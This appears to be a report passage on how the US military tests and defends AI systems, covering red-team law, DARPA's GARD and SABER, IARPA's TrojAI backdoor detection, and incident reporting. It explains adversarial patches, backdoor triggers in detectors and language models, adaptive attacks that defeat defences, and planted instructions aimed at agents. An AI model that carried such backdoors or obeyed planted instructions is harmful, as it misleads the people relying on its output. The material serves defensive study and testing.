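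Young Bang, a senior official in the Army's acquisition office, described the Army's Break AI initiative as putting algorithms through the government's verification and testing processes so that they would be free of flaws before soldiers received them. ExecutiveGov's *Army Unveils 2 Initiatives Under 500-Day AI Implementation Plan* reports that he linked the initiative to progress toward artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

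Both efforts were part of a 500-day plan that would have ended around the beginning of 2026. The Army hoped to have a formal AI acquisition programme by 2026, according to Federal News Network's *Army wraps up 100-day sprint, plots next steps for AI*. It does not appear to have published results from either effort.

Some of the testing may have continued under Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build a "pipeline of trusted AI solutions" (US Army, *Accelerating the Army's AI Strategy*). European Security & Defence's *The Pentagon's New Project Linchpin* (2025) lists the Army's research laboratories and the department's AI office among the project's partners. The pipeline would be a natural place for attack tests because every model would pass through it before reaching soldiers.

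### Who is left to do the testing

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the operational test office in 2025. *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that the House Appropriations Committee asked him in June to explain them. The committee wrote that the need for independent testing was widely understood to be growing, especially in cyber and electronic warfare. Hegseth gave some idea of his thinking in a January 2026 speech, when he listed testing among the barriers to adopting AI quickly.

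His concern has some merit, because a test that repeats the contractor's own work wastes time. But the committee's objection is stronger for AI than for most equipment. The important measurements require people who can attack a model, and a smaller office would find it harder to keep them. A contractor that tests its own detector also has a reason not to try too hard to fool it.

The fiscal year 2025 report from the office, known as DOT&E, describes gaps in the department's ability to test cyber defences, electronic warfare and unmanned systems. DOT&E warns that poor test resources reduce the department's capacity to field resilient weapons. The office has just lost staff, so it has an interest in making this case. The gaps involve ranges, instruments and stand-ins for enemy weapons as well as people, so they don't show what effect the staff cuts had.

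Congress responded with Section 904 of the 2026 defence act, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the office each year, according to Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation* (2025), a law firm's summary of the final text. The section also protects several test programmes until 30 September 2027, including one that assesses the department's cyber defences. The secretary can still cut them after sending Congress a detailed justification and waiting 30 days.

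Section 1507 bars the department from eliminating, merging or reducing NSA-certified red teams that take part in operational tests unless the secretary first certifies the reasons to Congress. According to Akin Gump, the certification must include an analysis of the cost and the effects on staff, operations and the use of intelligence. The NSA's AI security centre has weaker protection, which covers closure but not cuts.

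Section 1507 preserves the Defense Department's cyber red teams but does not require them to attack AI. A 2024 department instruction set out the teams' scope and authority (Edwards, 2024). A team that is good at breaking into networks could probably steal a detector's weights or replace the model file, but designing a tarpaulin that fools the detector, or finding a backdoor in its weights, takes different skills. DARPA is developing an operational red team for AI that would combine both sets of skills.

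### Section 1533

The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) orders the secretary to set up a cross-department team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The head of the AI office leads the team, and its members come from the military services, the combatant commands and the offices for information technology, research and procurement. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures and security requirements. It could therefore settle how well a detector must perform before anyone may use it, which the tailoring guide leaves open.

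The team was due to be set up by 1 June 2026 and has until 1 June 2027 to finish the framework. The secretary must then assess all the department's major AI systems by 1 January 2028. If there were 50, that would mean about seven a month, which leaves little time for serious attacks on each. The secretary must brief the defence committees within 30 days of each step, but section 1533 does not require a public report. The team closes at the end of 2030, and another part of the department takes over its work.

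The definition of a major system may exclude some of the most important ones. To qualify, a system must have at least 500 users in the department each year and meet criteria for its purpose and the harm that a compromise would do. GenAI.mil easily has enough users, but a vehicle detector used by 40 drone analysts does not, even if a tank column's movements depend on what they see. The team may write guidelines for smaller systems, but the requirement to assess every major system by 2028 would not cover them.

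Section 1533 also does not mention attack testing. The team could include it under test procedures or security requirements, and has good reason to, because a framework that measured only clean accuracy would always rank detector A higher. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1534 creates a task force on AI sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments for experiments and training. Testers could use these to attack an AI agent without risking a real mailbox.

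### Commercial models

The operational test manual assumes that the department can negotiate for a model's weights and training data. A company that builds a detector for the Army may agree, but the developer of a leading language model will usually refuse, because the weights are its most valuable property. Testers then have to use the same interface as other customers.

Testers can still learn a lot by trying jailbreaks, planting instructions in documents and measuring how often the model follows them. They can connect the model to mock databases and check whether it requests records its task doesn't require. They can also test the permissions, filters, human approvals and other controls the department adds, which for an agent may matter more than the model.

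Without the weights, testers can carry out only black-box attacks, so their results may make the system look safer than it would be against a spy who had stolen the weights. They also have to guess what might trigger a backdoor. For example, they could try 20 symbols in 12 colours at 50 positions on a vehicle's roof. A computer can process those 12,000 pictures quickly, but the trigger may be a symbol they didn't try.

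Without access to the training data, testers cannot check where it came from or whether it already contains their test questions. A model that has memorised the answers will score well but may fail on new questions. Writing new questions and keeping them secret helps, but testing through a vendor's interface reveals them to the vendor, which can keep them unless the contract forbids it. The vendor may also update the model after testing, leaving the department with results for a model it no longer uses.

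Testers can get the weights of an openly published model and attack them directly, but they often still lack the training data. Some senators want an NSA test-bed that would let researchers study closed models in more depth, with the developer's consent.

Testing with the Commerce Department's AI centre at NIST could fill some of these gaps. Section 1533 requires procedures for the Defense Department to use other agencies' assessments to meet its own requirements. If the Commerce centre had already spent weeks trying to jailbreak a commercial model, the Defense Department would not need to repeat that work, and its testers could focus on military uses. A developer might also give one civilian agency deeper access than it would give every military buyer.

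Joint testing would be better than accepting a finished report, because military testers could contribute realistic tasks and learn how the civilian team worked. Under either arrangement, the department would still need to test its own system. Civilian testers might find that a model usually resists planted instructions, but that result would not show what happens when an Army unit connects the model to the personnel database.

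### What a passed test shows

When a red team finds nothing serious, the result applies only to that team, with the time and access it had. It doesn't prove that the system is secure, because a different team, or the same team with another month, might have got through.

Suppose 100 attempts to fool a model all fail. If they were a random sample of the attempts an enemy would make, the testers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 per cent of such attempts would succeed. Even at 3 per cent, an enemy would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. The sample is also never random, because testers try only the attacks they think of and an enemy will look for others.

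A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one, because one working attack proves that a weakness exists. Red-teaming is therefore most useful when engineers repair what the team finds and then have the team attack again, preferably with new members and more access. A programme manager who treats the test as an exam to pass will be tempted to hire a lenient team and give it little time.

A passing result also becomes less useful over time. It no longer describes the system in use once engineers retrain the detector, a vendor updates its language model, or a unit gives an agent access to another database. Enemies improve their attacks too, so even an unchanged model can become easier to fool. Before considering whether the system passed, an official who relies on a red-team report should check which version the team attacked, how long the team had, and whether it had access to the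 model's weights.

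## Research programmes on defences against manipulation and backdoors

In 2019 two government agencies that fund research, DARPA and IARPA, announced programmes to find defences. DARPA's GARD dealt with altered inputs, such as the patterned tarpaulin, and IARPA's TrojAI dealt with backdoors. In 2025 DARPA added SABER, a programme to build a red team that will test whether attacks on AI work against military vehicles and drones outside the laboratory.

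### GARD

DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in February 2019. Most defences at the time protected only against attacks their designers had chosen in advance, according to DARPA (2019). The programme's two main aims, according to DARPA's public page *GARD*, are to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable and to create defences that work against broad categories of attack.

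In its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA planned to fund several teams in one technical area and one team in another. Intel (2020) announced that it would lead one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology for four years. DARPA's public page gives no figures for how well any GARD defence worked. The difficulties of defence are easier to see in two general methods, adversarial training and randomised smoothing.

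### Training on the worst case

An evader looks for the change δ that makes a model's loss as large as possible. In adversarial training, engineers look for weights θ that keep even this worst-case loss small, on average over the training pictures:

minimise over θ: average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i ]

The training program alternates between the two halves of the formula. It first attacks each picture in a batch, which approximates the inner maximum. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked pictures, which keep their correct labels. The model therefore trains on pictures of tanks that the program has altered to look like trucks to the model, and the alterations change as the model does.

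Adversarial training takes a lot of computing. If the attack uses ten steps, and each takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, training takes roughly eleven times as long. A vehicle detector that normally trains in a day would take about eleven days each time engineers retrained it. They can use fewer steps, but training against a weaker attack may leave the model vulnerable to a stronger one.

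Adversarial training usually also makes the model less accurate on ordinary pictures. Suppose a certain pixel is on average 0.005 brighter in pictures of tanks than in pictures of trucks. One such pixel is almost useless, but thousands together may separate tanks from trucks very well, and an ordinary model uses them all. An attacker who can shift every pixel by 0.01 can reverse all these differences. A model that has to withstand the attacker must therefore ignore them, which makes it less accurate even when nobody is attacking.

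The benefit is also limited to the kind of change used in training. A model trained against changes of 0.01 in every pixel may still fail against a tarpaulin, which changes a few hundred pixels by a large amount. Engineers can train on pictures with patches instead, but they have to guess the size and shape of the enemy's patch.

### A guarantee for small changes

Adversarial training comes with no proof that a cleverer attack would fail, but randomised smoothing provides one for attacks that make only small changes to a picture. The software makes many copies of the picture, adds fresh, normally distributed random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label.

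Let pA be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label, and pB the probability that it gives the runner-up. No change to the original picture smaller than the certified radius R can alter the result:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 0.64.

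The proof works because a change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes can't change much. In the worst case, a shift of size r lowers the winner's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). In the example, both probabilities reach 50 per cent when r is 0.64, and beyond that point the runner-up could win.

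A radius of 0.64 is too small to cover the attack on the simple linear classifier described earlier, which changed 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each, a change of size 1. A visible patch that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each by 0.5 makes a change of size 10, nearly 16 times the radius. To cover it with the same pA and pB, the engineers would need σ of about 7.8, almost eight times the difference between black and white. No classifier could find a tank under that much noise. Researchers have designed other guarantees for patches, but these assume a limit on the patch's size, which an enemy could exceed by using a larger patch.

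The guarantee also covers only whether the label changes, not whether it is correct. If the smoothed classifier labels a tank as a truck, the guarantee means that small changes to the image will not correct it. The software estimates pA and pB from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty. With 1,000 copies of every frame, a drone filming 30 frames a second would have to run the classifier 30,000 times a second.

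### Attackers who adapt

Researchers publish hundreds of defences against altered inputs every year, according to *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023). Many looked strong at first because their designers tested them only with fixed attacks that others had written for undefended models, whereas a real enemy would adapt the attack to the defence.

A defence might round off pixel values before the model receives them. Attacks that measure how the loss responds to tiny changes then fail, because the loss no longer responds. But the attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation, use that to calculate the best changes, and apply them to the real system. If the defence alters each picture at random, the attacker can design a change that works on average over many random alterations. If it adds a second model to catch suspicious pictures, the attacker can look for a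 change that fools both models. Defences like these block one method of finding harmful inputs, but the inputs still exist.

The 2023 paper broke a defence that a leading security venue had accepted. An attack designed for the defence reduced the protected model's accuracy to zero. The case is not typical, because the defence was chosen partly for being obviously insecure. Still, the defence had passed expert review, and its designers had departed in several ways from a published checklist for testing such defences.

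Under GARD, researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research produced a set of public tools to make good tests easier to run. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which began outside GARD, is a software library of attacks and defences. Armory is a testbed that runs ART's attacks on a defence in a chosen scenario and lets researchers alter the scenario to check that the result still holds (DARPA, 2021). APRICOT is a collection of images for testing object detectors against physical patches. Google's self-study materials contain "test dummies", each built on a common idea for a defence.

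The self-study materials probably address adaptive attackers most directly. A defence that survives every attack in a library may still fail against one written specially for it, so ART and Armory can set only a minimum standard. Writing such an attack takes skill, which researchers can develop by practising on simple defences. GARD's programme manager said in 2021 that the aim was to help researchers understand how their ideas really work and "avoid common mistakes", Edwards reported.

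DARPA planned to wind GARD down in fiscal year 2024 and pass its results to other parts of the department. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes DARPA official Matt Turek as saying that the department's AI office had received some of the tools and that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and noise patterns, though the claim about the defences is DARPA's judgement of its own programme. The transfer gave the office better ways to test a vehicle detector, but it does not show that any detector in service became harder to fool.

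### TrojAI

IARPA announced its Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) programme in February 2019. Work started in 2020, and in 2022 the agency extended it to cover removing backdoors as well as finding them, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), the defence contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International led the four teams that built the detectors. NIST ran the tests, with help from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories.

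The programme assumed a buyer who receives a finished model and cannot inspect the training data, much like the contractor who buys a general image-recognition model and adapts it for the Army. The testers built 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half of them. The models ranged in size from simple malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

In each round, NIST published some of the models, labelled as clean or backdoored, so that the teams could develop their detectors, and kept the rest secret. The teams sent their software to NIST, which ran it on the secret models with no network connection and posted the scores. The teams therefore could not examine the test models by hand. Early rounds provided around 1,000 practice models, but some later rounds provided only one clean model and one backdoored model, which is closer to what a real buyer would have.

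The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Two ways to look for a backdoor

Weight analysis checks a model for backdoors by examining its weights, without running the model. A program calculates summary statistics for each layer, such as the average weight, the largest weight and measures of the layer's overall structure. A classifier trained on models known to be clean or backdoored then uses these statistics to predict whether the model has a backdoor.

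Researchers at the University of California San Diego, part of the Arm team, found one reason this can work. If a yellow triangle makes a network label any picture a "truck", the network has to map a much wider range of internal patterns to that label than to the others. The last-layer weights for that label therefore tend to be unusually large, and a standard statistical test for outliers can detect them.

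Trigger inversion is a search for the trigger itself. For each label t, the program looks for the smallest patch that turns other pictures into t:

minimise over m and p: average of L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ·|m|

Here m marks which pixels the patch covers, p gives the patch's colours, |m| is the area covered, and λ sets how strongly the search favours a small patch. If a patch covering 1 per cent of the picture makes the model label nearly every picture "truck", while every other label needs a patch covering 20 per cent, the model probably has a backdoor for "truck", and the patch may well resemble a yellow triangle.

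Triggers made of words are harder to search for than triggers made of pixels because a program can't change a word by a small amount. Researchers at Purdue University and their partners avoided this problem in language models by searching for the hidden response instead of the trigger. Their program, BAIT, tries every token in the model's vocabulary as the first token of an answer. If the model then completes the same sentence with near certainty, whatever the prompt was, BAIT flags the model.

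ICSI's weight analysis checked all the models in under an hour in six of its seven reported rounds, but the object-detection round took about 34 hours. Trigger inversion generally needs much more computing because it runs each model many times. The table gives ICSI's scores for weight analysis and the best reported score for trigger inversion in the same rounds.

| Type of model | Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
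|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware classifier | December 2022 | 0.99 | not reported |
| Object detector | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Simple navigation agent | July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Question-answering model | August 2023 | 0.95 | not reported |
| Navigation agent, varied settings | August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware classifier | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifier | February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
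| Large language model | April 2024 | not reported | 1.00 |

Weight analysis worked best on small models. Reese and colleagues explain that a large model has more room for a backdoor, which can consist of many tiny changes to the weights. Trigger inversion worked better on object detectors, the type closest to the department's drone software. In the four image-classification rounds of 2020 and 2021, its best scores were between 0.91 and 0.93. Both methods did poorly on the network traffic classifiers, which were not especially large, so size can't fully explain the results.

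A method that works on one kind of model may also need substantial changes to work on another. Even within image classification, detectors built for one round often did much worse on models from another, although some teams' later entries generalised better.

### The perfect score on language models

The score of 1.00 for language models comes from 12 test models. If six had backdoors, a detector that normally catches 61 per cent of backdoored models would have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all six. BAIT averaged 0.98 in a larger trial of 125 language models, which is better evidence, but its developers had made most of those models themselves.

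The round also used a convenient kind of backdoor, in which a fixed phrase had to trigger a fixed response more than 95 per cent of the time. The testers later ran the four leading detectors, which all had perfect scores, on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In a similar experiment with the smaller question-answering models, the typical score fell by less than 0.05, so the problem does not affect every kind of model equally.

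An unreliable backdoor may still be useful to an enemy. If a trigger makes an intelligence summariser leave out an army unit one time in three, the enemy can put the trigger in many documents. The trigger could also be a topic instead of a phrase, and the response could be a slight bias that is worded differently each time. BAIT would probably miss such a backdoor because it searches for a fixed sentence. Despite the perfect score, Reese and colleagues regard traditional detection methods as obsolete for today's largest language models.

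### When most alarms are false

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors. The share among models the department might buy is unknown but surely much lower, so an alarm from the same detector would be much more likely to be false.

Suppose that 1 per cent of models have backdoors, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have backdoors and the detector flags 95 of these. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

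95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

In a TrojAI round, where half the models have backdoors, 95 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A buyer who saw only the test results would greatly overestimate how reliable its alarms are.

An all-clear is more reliable than an alarm. In this example, the detector passes 9,410 models, and only five of them have backdoors. But the risk was already only 1 in 100 before screening, and an enemy who can test backdoors against the detector in advance will choose one that it misses.

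If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of clean models, about 91 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Proving that a detector had such a low false-alarm rate would take a very large test. TrojAI's biggest test set had 504 models, about half of them clean. Even if a detector flagged none of the clean ones, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2 per cent, and at that rate fewer than half its alarms would be correct.

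Some false alarms come from weaknesses that nobody planted, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". A model that has seen cows mostly on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a vehicle detector might learn to associate a certain road surface with trucks. An enemy who discovers such a weakness can use it much like a backdoor, so the alarm is false only in the sense that there was no sabotage. The buyer should still repair the model, but has no reason to accuse the supplier.

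Combining the two methods would reduce false alarms. Weight analysis could quickly screen every model, and trigger inversion could then examine the ones it flagged. If the second detector had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 78 per cent of the models that both flagged would have backdoors. The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, since an unusual model may cause errors in both methods.

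Trigger inversion also produces a patch that engineers can test by pasting it onto new pictures of tanks and counting how many the model classifies as trucks. Recognising what the patch represents is harder. In a 2024 competition, survey participants picked the description of each recovered trigger from eight options. With one TrojAI method, they chose correctly 92 per cent of the time for a clownfish but 5 per cent of the time for a wood-grain texture, which is worse than guessing.

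### Removing a backdoor

TrojAI's last rounds tested whether software could repair a backdoored model. A repair that destroys the model's usefulness is no good, so the testers used a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in attack success / original attack success) × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 100 to 20 per cent and the model's accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent, its fidelity is about 0.76. One of Peraton's partners proposed retraining the model on randomly labelled pictures until it can no longer perform its task and the backdoor no longer works, then retraining it for the task on a small set of clean pictures.

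On image classifiers, removing some of the weights scored 0.52, while an SRI method that corrects the model's internal signals as it runs scored at least 0.94. Language models were much harder to repair. The best entry on a leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked about 66 per cent of the time after its repairs. That score overstates how well the repairs worked, because the average includes clean models, which get full marks for the first part of the formula.

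Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be sure of having removed a backdoor completely. A unit that has another suitable model should probably discard the suspect one. Discarding it may be impossible if it was expensive or several systems depend on it. A partial repair could then be worthwhile if people also check the model's output.

The programme's most visible products are its public test models and its leaderboard, though Reese and colleagues had hoped for more participation from outside researchers. In their chapter on the programme's impact, they name no agency that screens models with a TrojAI detector. They leave advanced reasoning models, AI agents and the largest language models to later research, and expect other DARPA and IARPA programmes to continue the work.

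### SABER

DARPA invited proposals for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) in March 2025, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025). The programme's manager, Army lieutenant colonel Nathaniel Bastian, presented it to potential bidders on 12 March in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025).

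SABER aims to build an AI red team that can serve as a model, with the tools and skills to attack military systems in realistic conditions. The team will focus on self-driving ground vehicles and aircraft that the department could deploy within one to three years. DARPA also wants the department to be able to keep using the red-teaming process, according to the programme's public page, *SABER*.

Researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. DARPA argues that the risk to AI systems on a battlefield is therefore largely unknown. Its SABER programme is meant to test whether an enemy with realistic access, time and equipment could make a complete military system fail.

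Laboratory results can be a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed in the field. In an invented example, a patch fools a drone's detector in 80 per cent of laboratory trials. In the field, there might be a 50 per cent chance that the drone passes at a suitable distance and angle, a 50 per cent chance that the pattern stays clear enough through dust and blur, and a 40 per cent chance that the other sensors and the operator all miss the error. The attack would then succeed about 8 per cent of the time. Obtaining real figures would require testing the whole system outdoors.

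The laboratory figure can also be too low, because an enemy does not have to attack the model directly. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that tampering with the software environment in which a model runs counts as a valid attack. An intruder who did this might blind the drone every time without using a patch.

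By December 2026 DARPA had published SABER's aims, its call for proposals, slides for bidders and answers to their questions. These documents describe a plan and contain no test results. Later results may stay secret, since a report on how to defeat an American drone would help an enemy.

SABER's test scenarios also leave out language models. When a bidder asked whether they were in scope, DARPA answered that it was focusing on discriminative AI, meaning models that classify or detect things. The programme could eventually show whether a tarpaulin works against a real drone, but it was not designed to test how a planted instruction affects an agent on GenAI.mil.

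## Sharing threat intelligence and responding to attacks on AI

The first sign of an attack on a military AI system will usually be that the system disagrees with another source, such as soldiers on the ground who count more tanks than the drones reported. The unit using the system then has to find the cause, limit the damage, repair the model and warn other users. Several organisations collect and share such warnings, but companies mostly take part voluntarily. The NSA, which probably knows the most about foreign attackers, also has reasons to keep some of what it knows secret.

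### A detector that stops finding tanks

Suppose a vehicle detector normally finds 95 per cent of tanks, but finds only 12 of the 20 that soldiers count on a road a drone has just filmed. If its errors were independent, a detector working normally would do this badly about three times in a million. The real chance is higher because tanks on the same road share the same light and dust, but the unit should still assume that something has changed.

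A few checks can narrow down the cause.

| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the model file's hash with the signed original | The hashes differ | Someone replaced the file, or it is damaged |
| Run stored test pictures through the system in the field | Accuracy has fallen, but the file is intact | A fault or tampering in the surrounding software |
| Film American tanks in the same area | The detector misses them too | Drift, such as snow, or a dirty lens |
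| Edit the missed frames to replace the tarpaulin's pattern with plain green | The detector now finds the tanks | The pattern |
| Run the missed frames through a detector trained on other data | The second detector finds the tanks | A weakness in the first model, possibly a backdoor |

None of these results proves an enemy intended the failure. A yellow triangle on a roof might be a unit badge that the detector happens to misclassify. Engineers would have to search the training data for evidence of sabotage. A hundred images of tanks with yellow triangles, all labelled "truck", would be strong evidence.

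The unit should limit the damage before it fully understands the attack. If someone may have broken into the server, administrators should disconnect it from the network but leave it switched on, because the contents of its memory disappear when the power goes off. If the attack involves an AI agent, they should first cancel its credentials so that it cannot send more email or change more records. A detector whose only fault is that it misses tanks does not threaten other systems, so the unit can leave it running while analysts watch the footage themselves. Switching it off would slow the analysts down, which may be what the enemy wants.

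Investigators will need the model file, the software versions, the logs and the original footage. The footage is essential after an evasion attack because the attack leaves nothing unusual in the log. But a camera that sends 5 megabits a second produces 54 gigabytes a day, so a unit with many drones may want to delete its footage after a few days. It may not suspect an attack until weeks later.

In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices for AI training and evaluation that deal with agents that act without instruction. According to the National Law Review, the practices treat prompt injection and backdoors as a different case.

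### Why a poisoned model cannot be patched

Some attacks are simple to repair, but poisoning is harder to undo. If an intruder swapped the model file, the unit can reinstall the signed original. If the enemy found a pattern that fools the detector, engineers can retrain the detector on pictures of that pattern.

A poisoned detector is harder to repair than ordinary software with a security flaw, where a programmer can usually find the faulty lines and rewrite only those. The detector's fault lies in its weights, and engineers cannot tell by reading them which ones to change. The weights that make it label a tank marked with a yellow triangle as a truck may also help it recognise real trucks.

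Engineers can't simply subtract the effect of the poisoned pictures either. In its basic form, each step of training changes the weights like this:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ, Bₜ)

Here θₜ is the set of weights before step t, Bₜ is the batch of pictures used in that step, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. If batch 5 contains a poisoned picture, it alters θ₆, so the program calculates a different ∇L at step 6, which alters θ₇, and so on to the end of training. Undoing step 5 alone would leave the later effects in place.

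The dependable remedy is to restore a copy of the weights saved before the model trained on any poisoned pictures, then repeat the training from that point without them. Training programs usually shuffle the pictures, so the first poisoned one tends to appear early, and engineers may have to start from the beginning.

They also need to know which pictures to leave out. If the records show that a dishonest subcontractor labelled 5,000 of the 50,000 pictures, the contractor can discard or relabel all 5,000. If the backdoor came with a purchased model, the contractor probably doesn't have the vendor's training data and will need a different model. Engineers can use software to try to remove a backdoor without full retraining, but IARPA's tests showed that nobody can yet be sure it has worked.

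In the meantime, the unit could send every frame that contains a yellow triangle to an analyst. This would help only if the engineers had identified the trigger correctly. The model might also respond to an orange triangle or a second symbol that nobody has found.

Poisoning also takes longer to fix across the department than a software flaw, which a company can patch for all its customers overnight. A retrained detector is a new model that needs new tests, and every unit that adapted the poisoned version with its own pictures has to adapt the new one too.

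### Where to report an attack

When an enemy's pattern fools a detector, other users of the same model need to know the model's exact version, what the pattern looks like and when the detector failed. In ordinary cybersecurity, a company that learns of a hostile internet address can block it within minutes. But a picture of a tarpaulin bearing the pattern does not improve any detector until the owner retrains it, although analysts can start looking for the tarpaulin at once. A widely shared warning may also reach the enemy, who can then change the pattern.

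Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which the department sponsors, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team in 2023. The institute has coordinated responses to computer security problems since 1988. Researchers who find a flaw can report it to the institute's CERT Coordination Center, which contacts the affected companies and normally publishes the flaw after 45 days, whether or not they have fixed it.

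Some of the centre's warnings concern ordinary software flaws in AI products. In January 2024 it warned that certain graphics chips let one program read data that another had left in memory, which could include a language model's answers. That April it warned about model files that could run hostile code through older versions of Keras, a popular AI library. In 2025 it also warned about two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies. The companies could add filters or retrain their models in response, but they had no single faulty line of code to correct.

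MITRE's ATLAS catalogue helps people describe attacks in the same terms. It divides them into tactics, the attacker's immediate aims, and techniques, the ways of achieving those aims. It also contains case studies, some of real crimes and others of researchers' demonstrations. In one of the crimes, two people in China fed false video to a tax office's face-recognition system and collected $77 million through fraudulent invoices. The catalogue is useful for planning tests, but the number of case studies is a poor measure of how often attacks happen, because MITRE can include only attacks that someone has noticed and disclosed.

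In October 2024, MITRE and more than 15 companies launched a program for sharing anonymized reports of AI incidents. This should make it easier for a company to admit that it was attacked, but anonymizing a report can also remove the details other users need most, such as the name and version of a poisoned model.

CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025, after two exercises with government agencies and companies. The playbook lists what a company should include when it reports an incident or a weakness, and explains how CISA may pass the information on. Reporting is voluntary. The playbook relies partly on a 2015 law that protects companies from some legal risks when they share information about cyber threats. Congress let that law lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025, so a company's lawyers might reasonably hesitate to rely on it.

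The NSA's centre also works with companies, but the agency does not appear to publish how many AI companies take part or how many warnings it has given them. A joint advisory by the NSA, the FBI and CISA is an example of what the agency can contribute. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, the agencies accuse six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of copying abilities from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used distillation, a form of model extraction in which engineers train one model on another's answers.

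This accusation is much more specific than the NSA's claim that adversaries are using tools against AI. The agencies name the copied models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and say the Chinese government probably knew about the activity. The targets were commercial models, but the department's GenAI.mil portal offers models from three of those four families, so an enemy could use a copy to practice attacks on the portal.

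The advisory also shows why companies need to share information. ExecutiveGov reports that the Chinese companies spread their queries across the developers' own services, cloud platforms and resellers. If a company copying a model sends a million queries through 50 accounts, split evenly among ten providers, each provider sees only 100,000, which may look like normal business. The agencies recommend that providers work together to link such activity.

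They also advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, which makes the answers less useful for training. But a contractor that runs thousands of documents through a commercial model for legitimate work might be mistaken for someone trying to copy it, and unknowingly receive slightly worse answers.

President Trump added another channel by executive order in June 2026. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* describes it as a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, that coordinates the discovery and patching of vulnerabilities. The order mainly concerns AI that finds flaws in other software, so the clearinghouse would be poorly suited to handling an attack that fools a tank detector, especially since no patch exists for that problem.

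Voluntary reporting also depends on trust, which the government damaged the same month by forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, calls the episode a "pickup game", in which the two sides made up the rules as they went. She is mainly concerned with the misuse of AI, but a company that fears losing a product has as much reason to keep quiet about an attack on it as about its misuse.

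### The Senate's proposals

The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 covers information sharing in section 701, incident records in section 703 and the disclosure of AI weaknesses in section 710. None of these sections is law, and the bill still depends largely on the annual defence act. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called that act's future uncertain on 17 November. Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the defence act and military spending together, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

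Section 701 would give the NSA 180 days to start a three-year pilot in which its AI security centre shares intelligence with AI companies. The centre could warn one company privately or bring several together. It would have to write procedures for removing secrets from its reports, for instance by adding a "tear line" with a summary below it that more people may read. Company employees with security clearances could see more. If the centre learned that a foreign service had poisoned a public image collection, it could tell developers which pictures to remove without revealing how it knew.

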